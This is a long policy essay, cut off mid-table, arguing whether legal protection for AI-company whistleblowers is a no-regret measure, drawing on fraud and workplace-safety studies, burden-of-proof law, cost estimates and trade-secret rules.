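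The argument for the ban starts from the fact that AI companies know far more about their models than governments do. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, made this point in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They wrote that the leading companies now rarely publish their most advanced research, and that a badly informed public could pass harmful laws or fail to act when it should. Employees can supply some of the missing information. Bullock and Arnold expect them to remain useful however much governments learn by other means, since even the SEC, which oversees a thoroughly regulated market, has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion.

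The value of such information depends on whether it changes a decision. Suppose legislators put the chance of small, moderate and severe risk at 60, 30 and 10%. Using the figures in the table, licensing would have an expected value of 0.6 × (−30) + 0.3 × (−5) + 0.1 × 100 = −9.5, so they would reject it. If they knew which scenario they were in, they would adopt licensing only when the risk was severe. They would gain 100 units in one case out of ten, so perfect information would be worth 10 units on average. A ban on retaliation would provide this information much less reliably. If it created a one-in-five chance that an employee would warn the government of a severe danger in time, it would be worth 20 units in the severe scenario, as in the table, and 2 units on average.

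This calculation assumes that somebody receives the warning, understands it and acts. It also counts only the value of bad news, though the protections might also be useful to people who worry about overregulation. When employees are afraid to speak, a lack of complaints is almost no evidence of safety. If they could speak safely and still reported no serious danger, legislators would have slightly more reason to hold back on regulation, though it would be easy to overstate this.

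The ban also leaves companies free to build and sell what they like, without having to change a product or wait for approval. Bullock and Arnold point out that a company complies simply by not retaliating against people who lawfully disclose wrongdoing to the government. Rules that do require approval can do great harm if legislators have misjudged the danger. Winter and Bullock (2026) use nuclear power as a warning in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under uncertainty. They write that regulation made nuclear power uncompetitive, and that air pollution it could have prevented has probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths.

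If nothing is wrong at a company, its employees have little to report and the ban has little effect. Winter and Bullock accept that it would not be "totally costless", because disgruntled former employees might bring frivolous lawsuits, but they do not think this would seriously hinder innovation.

The ban also becomes more valuable as models become more dangerous, because each warning could prevent more harm. Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software. They write that a company that released a similar model to the public without warning probably wouldn't have broken any law, but might have caused significant harm.

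These steps make a good case for the ban if the risk is moderate or severe. The case is harder to make if the risk is small, because existing law already provides much of the benefit. In *Whistleblower Protections Comments*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) told California's working group on AI that, given section 1102.5, further protection for reports of lawbreaking would probably be redundant unless it added something new, such as cover for dangers that break no law. Winter and Bullock write that if AI progress levels off, the policies they recommend, including whistleblower protection, "would mostly be redundant". They justify spending public money on those policies by arguing that even a 5% chance of making the arrival of transformative AI go better would be worth the cost. This argument may well be right, but it depends on transformative AI being possible, so it supports a low-regret measure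 rather than a no-regret one.

A ban could pass the strict test if it covered dangers that matter even if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. LawAI, the institute where Bullock and Arnold work, gives the example of a model that offers very effective advice on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. Even people who don't believe in superintelligence would want to hear about that. LawAI also expects a specific law to encourage some employees who are already protected to speak up, because they may read about it in the news and find it easier to understand than a patchwork of older rules. A law limited to catastrophes would offer much less if AI's risks turn out to be small. The no-regret argument therefore works best for a fairly broad law, but much of the political support is for narrow ones.

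### Notices, channels and government offices

Few advocates want only a ban. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, Ganz and Koch (2026) also make recommendations on disclosure channels, notices telling employees their rights, and the duties of the agencies that receive reports. LawAI wants any federal law to set up a formal reporting process, such as a hotline or a designated office.

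The claim that a ban imposes no duties does not apply to these additions, which require someone to act. A notice costs very little. An anonymous channel inside a company costs more, because the company must run it securely, investigate reports and avoid accidentally identifying the sender. A government office needs staff who can understand a technical report and keep it confidential, and taxpayers must fund it even in years when nobody reports anything important.

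The additions may also produce much of the benefit. Bullock and Arnold suggested to the California working group that handling disclosures properly might matter even more than protecting the people who make them. They warned that without a designated office, officials may not know who should process a report or pass it to decision-makers, and may ignore critical information. They saw "great option value" in building this capacity early, because it would let a government respond quickly to dangers nobody can yet predict.

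So it would be misleading to combine the low cost of a bare ban with the benefits of a complete reporting system. The IPCC found a similar problem in climate research, where most studies of no-regret options had left out some of the costs of implementing them. Legislators who want the complete system have to count its full cost. It might still pass the no-regret test, since a hotline is cheap compared with almost any other form of AI regulation, but advocates have to show this separately.

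### Support from people who disagree about AI

Whistleblower protection drew support from both sides of the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. Ball and Kokotajlo disagreed about the bill, and still did after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. But they jointly endorsed its whistleblower provisions, which covered reports of lawbreaking or extreme risks, as "reasonably close to the ideal" and proposed them as the starting point for further discussion.

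After the veto, Newsom appointed the working group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and the report's draft included a section on protecting whistleblowers. SB 53, a narrower bill that followed in 2025, won over some of SB 1047's prominent opponents. Bullock and Arnold describe Ball and Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as libertarian-minded and focused on innovation, and say both men reacted favourably to an early version of the bill.

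The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect reports of danger nationwide, has sponsors from both parties. Grassley introduced it in the Senate in May 2025 with a group of three Republicans and three Democrats. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the House version. Obernolte also led a push to block state AI laws, so he is very unlikely to have seen whistleblower protection as a step towards heavy regulation.

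*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, includes the sentence "Whistleblower protections should be strengthened." All five signatories endorsed it despite disagreeing widely about AI's future. Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors on *AI 2027* expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expected gradual change like the change that followed electricity or the internet. The five also described many of the actions they agreed on as "sensible in any possible future world", which is close to the definition of a no-regret measure.

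Kokotajlo's signature is weak evidence of broad agreement, since he had been campaigning for these protections since 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan's support is better evidence, because they endorsed stronger protections despite doubting the scenarios that alarmed him. The statement shows that people with very different forecasts want stronger protections. However, they might not support the same bill, because the statement does not specify who should be protected or for which disclosures, and it gives no estimate of costs.

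### Disagreement about scope

Supporters disagree about which reports to protect. The California working group's draft seemed to suggest protecting reports of dangers that break no law only when the company had violated its own policies. Bullock and Arnold objected that this would discourage companies from adopting strict policies, because each commitment would give employees another ground for a protected report.

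The early version of SB 53 avoided that problem but set a very high threshold. A report of danger had to concern a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, or causing at least $1 billion in damage, through one of four listed routes, such as a cyberattack or a loss of control over the model. LawAI thought the drafters had clearly aimed to minimise controversy, and that a worker who reported the model that helps terrorists with conventional explosives would probably not have been protected. It preferred the "substantial and specific danger" standard that Illinois applies to workers in every industry. The version of SB 53 that became law lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* still criticises it for leaving out most workers at AI companies and every danger short of a catastrophe.

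People who favour narrow rules have a serious concern about what broader ones would let employees disclose. LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of its employees. Public disclosure of a dangerous capability might also help criminals or hostile governments to reproduce it. LawAI proposes protecting a wide range of reports but, if companies remain worried, requiring employees to send them to a designated government office. That requirement would not satisfy the signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter, who wanted employees to be free to go public when other routes had failed.

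Ball, Casado, Obernolte and Kokotajlo can thus all be said to support AI whistleblower protection without agreeing on a law that would protect a particular employee. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the details often separate a statute that works from "one that merely looks reassuring". A law so narrow that hardly anyone could use it would have almost no downsides and might attract the broadest coalition, but it would also have almost no benefits.

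### A cheap law in place of a stronger one

Someone who believes the risk is severe may worry that legislators will pass a whistleblower law, announce that they have dealt with AI safety, and stop there. The usual test for a no-regret measure does not account for this danger because it compares the measure with doing nothing. The IPCC mentioned a broader definition, under which a no-regret policy must also not block a better outcome later, but noted that research on cutting emissions had not adopted it.

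The figures in the table give a rough idea of when the worry is justified. Suppose the risk is severe and, without a ban on retaliation, legislators have a 50% chance of introducing licensing in time. The expected benefit is then 50. If they pass the ban first, the benefit is 100 if licensing follows and 20 if it does not, so the ban leaves the public worse off only if it reduces the chance of licensing to below 37.5%. If the chance of licensing without the ban was under 20%, the public is better off with the ban even if it reduces that chance to zero. And if the risk is small or moderate, the public gains when the ban displaces licensing, because licensing would have done more harm than good.

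Winter and Bullock think that people who want stricter rules should support modest measures anyway. They argue that the most sweeping proposals, such as a treaty against developing frontier AI, have no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so a modest law would do little to displace stricter ones. A whistleblower's report could also supply the evidence that persuades legislators to go further. The IPCC likewise listed the risk of net damage, aversion to risk and the precautionary principle as reasons for governments to go beyond no-regret measures.

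A narrow whistleblower law seems more likely to prevent a broader one than to prevent licensing, because legislators rarely want to reopen a subject they have just dealt with. Winter and Bullock themselves warn that regulatory regimes are hard to change once in place. California, however, widened section 1102.5 in stages, though partly in response to corporate scandals.

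## Do whistleblower protections work?

The argument that a ban on retaliation is a no-regret measure depends on the ban bringing out warnings that employees would otherwise keep to themselves. AI-specific laws are too new for researchers to test this. California's SB 53, for example, took effect only in January 2026. Most of the evidence comes from corporate fraud and workplace safety, where researchers have decades of cases to compare.

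A good law should help bring problems to light and protect the people who report them, but it can do one without the other. An employee may expose a fraud and never work in the industry again, or may win damages for retaliation even though nobody acted on the report.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They drew the cases from 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, excluding smaller companies and weak claims, and read about 800 news articles on each to identify who first brought the alleged fraud to light. In 64 cases it was the company's own management or board. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, journalists and industry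 regulators 13% each, and the SEC 7%.

The researchers credited each case to whoever set the scandal in motion. Under that rule, the Enron whistleblower was the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the press usually calls the whistleblower. If an employee secretly tipped off a reporter, the case would be credited to the media, so the 17% figure for employees may be too low.

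Employees clearly matter, but they might have spoken up without any legal protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act allows a crude test because Congress passed it in July 2002, partway through the period. Employees' share of the cases fell from 18% to 13% after the Act passed, and Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that its protections had any effect.

This is fairly weak evidence against the ban. Auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% after the same scandals brought them new duties and greater legal risk. Since the shares add up to 100%, employees' share could have fallen even if as many of them came forward as before. The sample also leaves out any fraud that a company stopped early after an internal report, and much of the benefit of a ban on retaliation might come from those cases.

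### Reports inside companies

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports that employees and others had submitted to more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. Companies whose reporting systems were used more had less legal trouble. According to a summary published by NAVEX Global (2018), the vendor that supplied the data, an increase in use of one standard deviation was associated with 6.9% fewer lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years. An increase of that size is roughly the difference between an average company and one whose system is used more than those of five-sixths of the others.

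This is only an association, because nobody assigned companies to use their systems more or less. The more active companies were also typically more profitable and longer established, and good management could explain both the reports and the lack of lawsuits. A vendor of reporting systems also has an interest in the result.

The study still helps counter the assumption that many complaints mean a badly run company. Compliance officers told the researchers that many executive teams aimed to receive no reports. A company can easily achieve that by not telling its staff that the reporting system exists.

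### What a ban on retaliation does by itself

To find out whether reducing the risk of speaking up leads to more reporting, researchers look for times when that risk fell for reasons unrelated to the employer. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used large increases in unemployment benefits, which give workers less to fear from retaliation because they would receive more money if they lost their jobs. When benefits rose, workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also recorded more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints must have been about real hazards. The increase came mainly at companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations, which suggests that fear had been keeping workers quiet.

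Higher benefits reduce the harm from retaliation but do not forbid it. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) comes closer to testing a ban. It examines the court-made rule against dismissals that violate public policy, which offers no reward for information. One state had the rule in 1970, 15 had it by 1980 and 42 by 1990. Because courts adopted it at different times, the researchers could compare changes in injuries between states that had just adopted it and states that had not, over the same years. If injuries fell by 15% in the adopting states and 3% in the others, for example, they would credit the rule with the difference of about 12 points. This method assumes that injuries would have followed similar trends in both groups without the rule.

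The rule reduced workplace injuries and illnesses by an estimated 11 to 13%. The reduction began the year after adoption and lasted several years, and employers also complied better with safety regulations. Not all of the reduction can be attributed to whistleblowing, because the rule also protected injured workers who claimed compensation. But the result shows that a ban on retaliation can prevent harm even if most workers never use it, since employers who cannot silence complaints have more reason to fix hazards.

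Statutes protecting whistleblowers had less effect, and Johnson and colleagues found only suggestive evidence that they reduced injuries on average. The reduction was larger in states that imposed heavier penalties on employers who broke the law. Under the court-made rule, workers could win punitive damages, which are meant to punish the employer and can greatly exceed lost pay. Many statutes carried much smaller penalties. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Act, for instance, imposes no fine for retaliation.

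The most important finding for anyone drafting an AI law is probably that a ban on retaliation seems to change what employers do when retaliating costs them enough. California's $10,000 penalty is too small to do that unless employers also have to pay substantial damages.

Workers also have to know that they are protected. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) explains that employees are often unaware of regulators' reporting programmes or doubt that anyone will investigate. Workers who know the rules may change where they report. After the Supreme Court decided in 2018 that the Dodd-Frank Act protects only people who have reported to the SEC, the agency received a record number of tips. Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018) attributes the rise partly to that ruling, although record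 awards in the same year may also have attracted attention.

### What cash awards add

Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can collect 15 to 30% of the money it recovers. These awards are especially relevant in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in their sample, compared with 14% in other industries.

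The gap remained after adjusting for regulation and for how hierarchical companies in each industry were, and healthcare did not have a larger share of frivolous lawsuits. Money is a plausible explanation, but healthcare could still differ in some unmeasured way. For example, billing records might make fraud easier for ordinary staff to recognise.

The Dodd-Frank Act extended awards to securities violations generally. Its effects are hard to evaluate because it applied to public companies at almost the same time, leaving no obvious comparison group. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, used older state laws to create one. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia already had laws that could reward someone for exposing financial fraud at a company in which the state's pension fund had invested. Dodd-Frank changed less for these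 companies than for the rest, where large rewards were new.

Berger and Lee compared the two groups using the F-score, which estimates from a company's financial statements how likely it is to have manipulated its accounts. This estimated likelihood fell by 12 to 22% at the newly exposed companies, relative to those already exposed to state laws. Berger and Lee then applied the midpoint, 17%, to a rough estimate that 11.2% of large public companies are engaged in fraud. On these figures, Dodd-Frank would have prevented fraud at about 1.9% of large public companies (0.17 × 11.2%).

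The comparison makes a causal effect fairly credible, but the F-score is only a warning sign of fraud. Dodd-Frank also introduced awards and a ban on retaliation together, so the result does not isolate the effect of the money. The state laws deterred more fraud where they offered whistleblowers more money, which comes closer to isolating that effect.

SEC awards can be large. By mid-2025 the agency had awarded $2.2 billion to 444 people, about $5 million each on average. The total varies widely from year to year. *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) gives totals of $600 million for 68 people in fiscal year 2023, $255 million for 47 people in 2024 and $60 million for 48 people in 2025. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, according to *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*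 (Whistleblower Network News). By August it had awarded $88 million, nearly 90% of it to three people. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that awards for the full year were more than double those of 2025.

These totals are a poor measure of how much wrongdoing the programme uncovers. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 tips, some 12,000 of them from two people. The SEC pays an award only if it imposes more than $1 million in sanctions, and the whistleblower receives 10 to 30% of what it collects. One person in 2025 helped staff understand complicated transactions and saved them significant time, but received no payment because the agency had collected nothing when it issued its order. Enforcement has also declined. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports 348 SEC enforcement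 actions and about $1.1 billion in monetary relief in fiscal year 2026, which leaves less money for future awards.

Together, the studies suggest that awards lead more employees to report wrongdoing, and that bans on retaliation can work without awards if the penalties are strong. They offer much less support for a weak ban with no award, which is the easiest kind of law to pass.

### How a worker proves retaliation

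Speaking up remains risky. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, 82% of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly. A whistleblower law is supposed to give such people a remedy, but they have to prove their case.

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a worker first complains to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that investigates retaliation under 25 federal statutes, most of them unrelated to workplace safety. Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections* describes the usual steps. An investigator checks that the complaint meets the basic legal requirements, asks the employer for its version and lets the worker reply. The investigator may then interview witnesses, review documents and try to arrange a settlement before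 deciding whether there is reasonable cause to believe retaliation occurred.

The worker has to establish four things. An example from OSHA illustrates them with an employee who called the agency about a fire hazard:

1. The worker did something the law protects. Here, she reported the hazard to OSHA.
2. The employer knew or suspected it. She told her employer that she had called.
3. The employer took action against her. It refused to let her swap shifts.
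4. Her report helped cause that action. The refusal came a few days after she told her employer, and nobody else had trouble swapping shifts.

Employers rarely admit the fourth point, so workers usually have to rely on circumstantial evidence such as timing, inconsistent explanations or better treatment of colleagues. How much they must prove depends on the law. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, they have to show that the employer would not have acted as it did if they had not made the report. The contributing-factor test in Sarbanes-Oxley is more generous, because workers only have to show that the report more likely than not played some part in the decision.

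The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action even if the worker had never made the report. This is a higher standard than the worker faces. Suppose a company fires an engineer who has missed several deadlines and has also told a supervisor that a safety claim was false. If emails show that managers discussed the report when they chose whom to dismiss, the engineer can probably meet the contributing-factor test. The company would then need strong evidence that it would have fired the engineer for the missed deadlines alone, such as evidence that it had fired others with similar records.

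In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court decided whether the worker must also prove that the employer meant to retaliate. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, had to certify that his published reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to make the reports more favourable to their business, and UBS dismissed him soon afterwards, citing a need to cut jobs. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the trial judge had not required proof of retaliatory intent.

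The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that Sarbanes-Oxley does not require whistleblowers to prove that their employer acted out of hostility. An employer can therefore break the law without any ill will, for instance if it removes someone who objects to traders' requests because it believes they would be happier elsewhere. The ruling helps workers because they can rarely prove what a manager felt.

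After Murray's victory, the appeals court set the verdict aside again in February 2025 and ordered a new trial, thirteen years after UBS had dismissed him. The trial judge had told jurors that a report could count if it "tended to" affect the decision to dismiss him, but the appeals court held that it must actually have affected the decision.

California applies a similar test to claims under section 1102.5. The state's Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that the worker has to show only that the report was a contributing factor in the retaliation. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Staff at most of the leading AI companies therefore have a favourable burden of proof, provided that their report concerned a violation of law.

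### How often workers win

The Labor Department very rarely rules in a worker's favour. The table totals the outcomes OSHA published for fiscal years 2018 to 2023.

| Outcome | All statutes OSHA enforces | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the worker | 203 (1%) | 9 (1%) |
| Settled | 4,570 (24%) | 156 (19%) |
| Dismissed | 10,808 (57%) | 466 (58%) |
| Worker took the case to court | 325 (2%) | 89 (11%) |
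| Withdrawn | 3,097 (16%) | 83 (10%) |
| Total | 19,003 | 803 |

Whistleblowers have long lost most of their cases. ISHN, a trade publication on workplace safety, counted 10,211 dismissals among 16,523 determinations between 2005 and 2012, or 62%. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), by the law professor Richard Moberly, examines more than 700 decisions from the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Workers won 3.6% of cases at the investigation stage and 6.5% of those they appealed to an administrative judge. Moberly found that officials read the Act narrowly and sometimes misapplied it. They often rejected cases on legal grounds, such as a missed deadline or an employer that the Act did not cover, so those workers did not benefit from the Act's favourable burden of proof.

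More than 1% of workers who file complaints get something, because settlements, which OSHA counts as positive outcomes, are far more common than formal wins. The totals don't separate settlements that may pay well from those that may pay very little. The share of complaints with merit may also be higher than 1%, although many dismissed complaints were presumably weak. The figures also leave out cases in which employers decided not to retaliate on their lawyers' advice, so a law that deterred all retaliation would produce no wins.

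Still, some good claims probably fail because of poor investigations. In an older review, the Labor Department's inspector general judged 80% of investigations inadequate, according to *Inspector General Rips OSHA Whistleblower Program*, a press release from the advocacy group PEER. Many had skipped basic steps such as interviewing witnesses.

More recent figures are mixed. OSHA received 14,125 complaints in fiscal year 2025 and opened 3,352 cases. It reduced the average age of pending investigations from 187 days to 151, although its whistleblower staff had shrunk from 145 to 114 in two years. OSHA acknowledges that a large backlog could deter workers from reporting hazards. The Department of Labor now plans to move responsibility for Sarbanes-Oxley and every other whistleblower statute OSHA handles, except the Occupational Safety and Health Act, to a new Office of Civil Rights.

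Workers who do win can receive large sums. JD Supra describes a case in which OSHA proposed an award of $22 million. The employer said it had eliminated the worker's position in a restructuring, and announced it would appeal.

### The OpenAI dismissal

The safety executive OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 would face the same problem of proof. Weeks earlier she had raised concerns about child safety and opposed a launch that the Wall Street Journal identified as "adult mode". OpenAI says it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

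If she sued under section 1102.5, she could easily show that OpenAI had taken action against her and could probably show that it knew about her objections. She would also need to have reasonably believed the launch would break a law. Concerns about children might meet that condition more easily than most warnings about AI, because many laws already protect children online.

The dispute would then be over why OpenAI acted against her. The timing helps her, and since 2024 California has presumed retaliation when an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of certain protected activity, unless the employer rebuts the presumption. But people who raise concerns can also commit misconduct, and a company must be able to act on a genuine complaint from a colleague. A court would look at when the male employee complained, whether the people who investigated either of them knew about the launch dispute,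 and how OpenAI had treated others accused of similar conduct.

The company would hold nearly all of that evidence, and some of it would be confidential for good reasons. She might obtain it through a lawsuit, but her colleagues have to decide whether to speak up without seeing it. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the difficulty of proving retaliation "is its own message to everyone still inside the company". That could be true even if OpenAI's account is correct, because employees who cannot tell a fair dismissal from a retaliatory one may keep quiet.

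The contributing-factor test would help the employee if both accounts of her dismissal were partly true. Suppose managers had received a credible complaint of discrimination against her, but dismissed her instead of warning her partly because she had opposed the launch. She would have shown a contributing factor, and OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed her for the discrimination alone.

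### How much carries over to AI

Frauds and safety hazards are easier to check than many AI risks. An inspector can see that a fire exit is blocked, and an accountant can compare a company's books with its bank statements. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos could tell that additional complaints were worthwhile because the regulator found more violations. If an AI researcher reports that a model might help someone build a weapon in a year's time, an official may have no accepted test of whether the researcher is right. A ban on retaliation might produce as many warnings about AI as about fraud or safety hazards, but fewer would lead to action unless the government could evaluate them.

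Deterrence may also be weaker when the danger is lawful. Employers in Johnson and colleagues' study had reason to fix hazards because complaints could lead to fines, bad publicity or higher insurance costs. Managers in Berger and Lee's study had reason to avoid fraud because the SEC could punish it. An AI company that releases a dangerous model without breaking any law risks embarrassment, and perhaps new regulation, but no sanction, so an award based on the sanctions an agency collects would pay the whistleblower nothing.

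AI whistleblowers are also easier to identify. Hundreds of people may know about a blocked fire exit, but perhaps only a dozen have seen the results of a particular safety test. The technical details in an unsigned report may therefore reveal who wrote it. Anonymity can also make a later retaliation claim harder to prove, since the company can deny knowing who made the report. Section 1102.5 helps a little by covering workers whom the employer only suspects of reporting, though they still have to prove the suspicion.

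Few companies train the largest models, so a researcher with a reputation for disloyalty could struggle to find similar work. Many of the whistleblowers in Dyck and colleagues' study reported having to change industry, and often town. One of them had exposed problems at Xerox, and his lawyer said he would "never get a job in Corporate America again". AI researchers may fare better because their skills are in such demand. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, was already working for Anthropic when he accused Sam Altman of lying. Competitors might be less willing to hire a worker who wants to warn about practices common to the whole industry.

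Johnson and colleagues found that the ban on retaliatory dismissal reduced injuries much more at unionised employers, where workers have help using their rights. Few AI researchers belong to a union, so most may need to get that help elsewhere, such as from a lawyer or a nonprofit.

More generous unemployment benefits can persuade a factory worker to report a hazard, but they would matter little to an AI company worker who could lose millions of dollars in unvested shares. Even the SEC's awards may not compensate for such a loss, since 14 of the people it paid in the first ten months of fiscal year 2026 received less than $500,000 each. A law that restored only lost salary would leave most of that loss uncovered.

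## What do these protections cost, and what harm can they do?

If AI turns out to pose little danger, whistleblower protections may bring only modest benefits. Even a fairly small cost could then outweigh those benefits, and the protections would not be a no-regret measure, meaning one worth adopting in every plausible scenario. There seems to be no full cost estimate for an AI whistleblower law. The closest figures come from a European directive, a federal antitrust bill and an early version of California's SB 53.

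### What employers pay

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2018) estimates the cost of a proposed directive to protect people who report breaches of EU law. Private companies would spend €543 million setting up reporting channels and €1.02 billion a year running them. Public bodies would spend €205 million on setup and €320 million a year after that. The combined running costs would be €1.34 billion a year, slightly more than the total printed in the summary. A medium-sized company would pay about €1,400 at the start and €1,050 a year, and most small companies would not need a channel.

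These figures come from multiplying the number of affected employers by the cost of the staff time each task would take. Receiving a report takes an hour, investigating it takes two days, and training takes each worker half an hour a year. Training accounts for €722 million, more than half of the annual total, though many workers may not need it every year. The calculation includes almost no cost for the ban on retaliation itself.

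Suppose an AI company has 5,000 employees whose time costs $200 an hour. Giving each of them half an hour of training a year would cost $500,000, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing. Investigating a claim that a model could help someone build a weapon would take far longer than two days. If it took five researchers a month, each report would cost about $160,000, and twenty reports a year would cost $3.2 million. A leading developer could easily afford that.

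The European Commission expected much larger benefits, worth €5.8 to €9.6 billion a year in public procurement alone. That estimate combines government spending, an index of fraud in each country and an assumption that effective protection can uncover 40% of fraud or corruption. The 40% is the weak point, because there were no European data on how far protection improves enforcement. If the benefits are proportional to that percentage, uncovering only 6 to 9% of fraud or corruption would still save enough to cover employers' running costs. However, these benefits are public money saved from fraud, and an AI safety law would save little or none, so the costs are a better guide to an AI law than the benefits.

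### What agencies and courts pay

American estimates are much lower, partly because the bills required less of employers. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of federal bills, examined a ban on retaliation against people who report antitrust violations. It expected OSHA, which handles the complaints, to need two or three more staff, at a cost of $2 million over five years. It expected employers' costs to be "minimal" because they would have to make only small changes to their procedures.

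The office's estimate assumes that Congress provides the money. If it does not, workers wait longer for a decision. Wilson and colleagues report that OSHA took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by John Barnett, a whistleblower at the aircraft maker Boeing.

The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) estimates that the bill would cost the state's Justice Department about $2 million a year for eight staff. But those staff would also have reviewed reports of safety incidents and enforced the bill's other rules, so whistleblowing accounts for only part of the cost. The estimate also predates the final amendments; by September, legislators had given the job of receiving incident reports to the state's emergency office, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). The committee could not estimate what the Labor Commissioner would spend on enforcing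 the whistleblower provisions, but thought it might be significant.

The committee put the cost of running a courtroom at about $1,000 an hour, so a five-day trial with six hours of hearings a day would cost the state about $30,000. None of these estimates includes either side's lawyers, who would probably cost far more. OSHA's figures on Sarbanes-Oxley cases suggest a rough ceiling on employers' defense costs. The agency closed about 134 of those cases a year between 2018 and 2023. If AI workers, a much smaller group, brought as many claims and each cost $200,000 to defend, employers would spend about $27 million a year.

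Damages paid to a wrongly dismissed worker transfer money from the company to the worker, so they are not a cost to society as a whole. Because the no-regret test concerns costs to society, it should include lawyers' fees and managers' time but exclude damages.

### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. An AI company's training methods would usually qualify, and some of its safety methods might too. An employee who wrongly discloses a trade secret can face a lawsuit or prosecution.

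Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given whistleblowers immunity from both. To qualify, according to LawAI, a worker must disclose the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". Wilson and colleagues note that a worker may also include the secret in a court complaint filed under seal.

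The second condition excludes dangers that break no law. One likely reason is that a company has no legitimate interest in hiding a crime, but few of its secrets would be secure if employees could disclose them whenever they thought a product was harmful. Under this condition, if an engineer in Illinois warns the government about a dangerous but lawful model, the federal immunity would not cover any trade secrets in the warning, even though the engineer is probably protected from dismissal. A new law could close this gap by granting immunity for every report that it protects from retaliation.

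Limiting protected disclosures to officials or lawyers keeps the commercial damage small. A trade secret loses its value when competitors learn it, and regulators do not build competing models. LawAI's concern that a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring the rival's staff applies mainly to laws that protect disclosures to anyone.

Many whistleblowers would not need to reveal a trade secret. Wilson and colleagues point out that a finding of substantial risk may not be a trade secret even if the test that produced it is. They also say that few whistleblowers are known to have revealed trade secrets. This is somewhat reassuring, but they advocate for these laws, and their examples could not include leaks that companies never discovered.

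Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, gave a different answer to companies' concerns, which was to limit which employees the law covered. He told the San Francisco Public Press that covering too many people would increase the number who might use the protections unfairly (*California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). Limiting who can receive a report seems a better way to protect secrets, because a covered senior safety researcher could leak far more than an excluded junior employee.

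### False and strategic reports

Protection might also attract reports from people with something to gain. For example, an employee who expects to be fired for poor work could file a complaint to make the dismissal look like retaliation. This is hard to study in real companies because researchers cannot see undetected misconduct. In *Whistleblower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) instead studied it in a laboratory, where they could observe every decision.

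They recruited 648 people, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg, to play one of six versions of a game. Each round involved an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander:

1. The employer could break a rule, which earned the employer 50 points and harmed the bystander.
2. The employee could report the employer to the prosecutor, whether or not the employer had broken the rule.
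3. The prosecutor saw only whether there was a report, and decided whether to pay for an investigation. An investigation always revealed the truth, and a guilty employer paid a fine of 60 points.
4. The employer could dismiss the employee, who then lost a wage of 40 points.

On average, half the employees were less productive than the available replacement, so employers had a reason to dismiss them whatever they reported. The main comparison was between a group that played without protection and a group in which employers could not dismiss anyone who made a report, true or false.

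| Outcome | No protection | Protection for any report |
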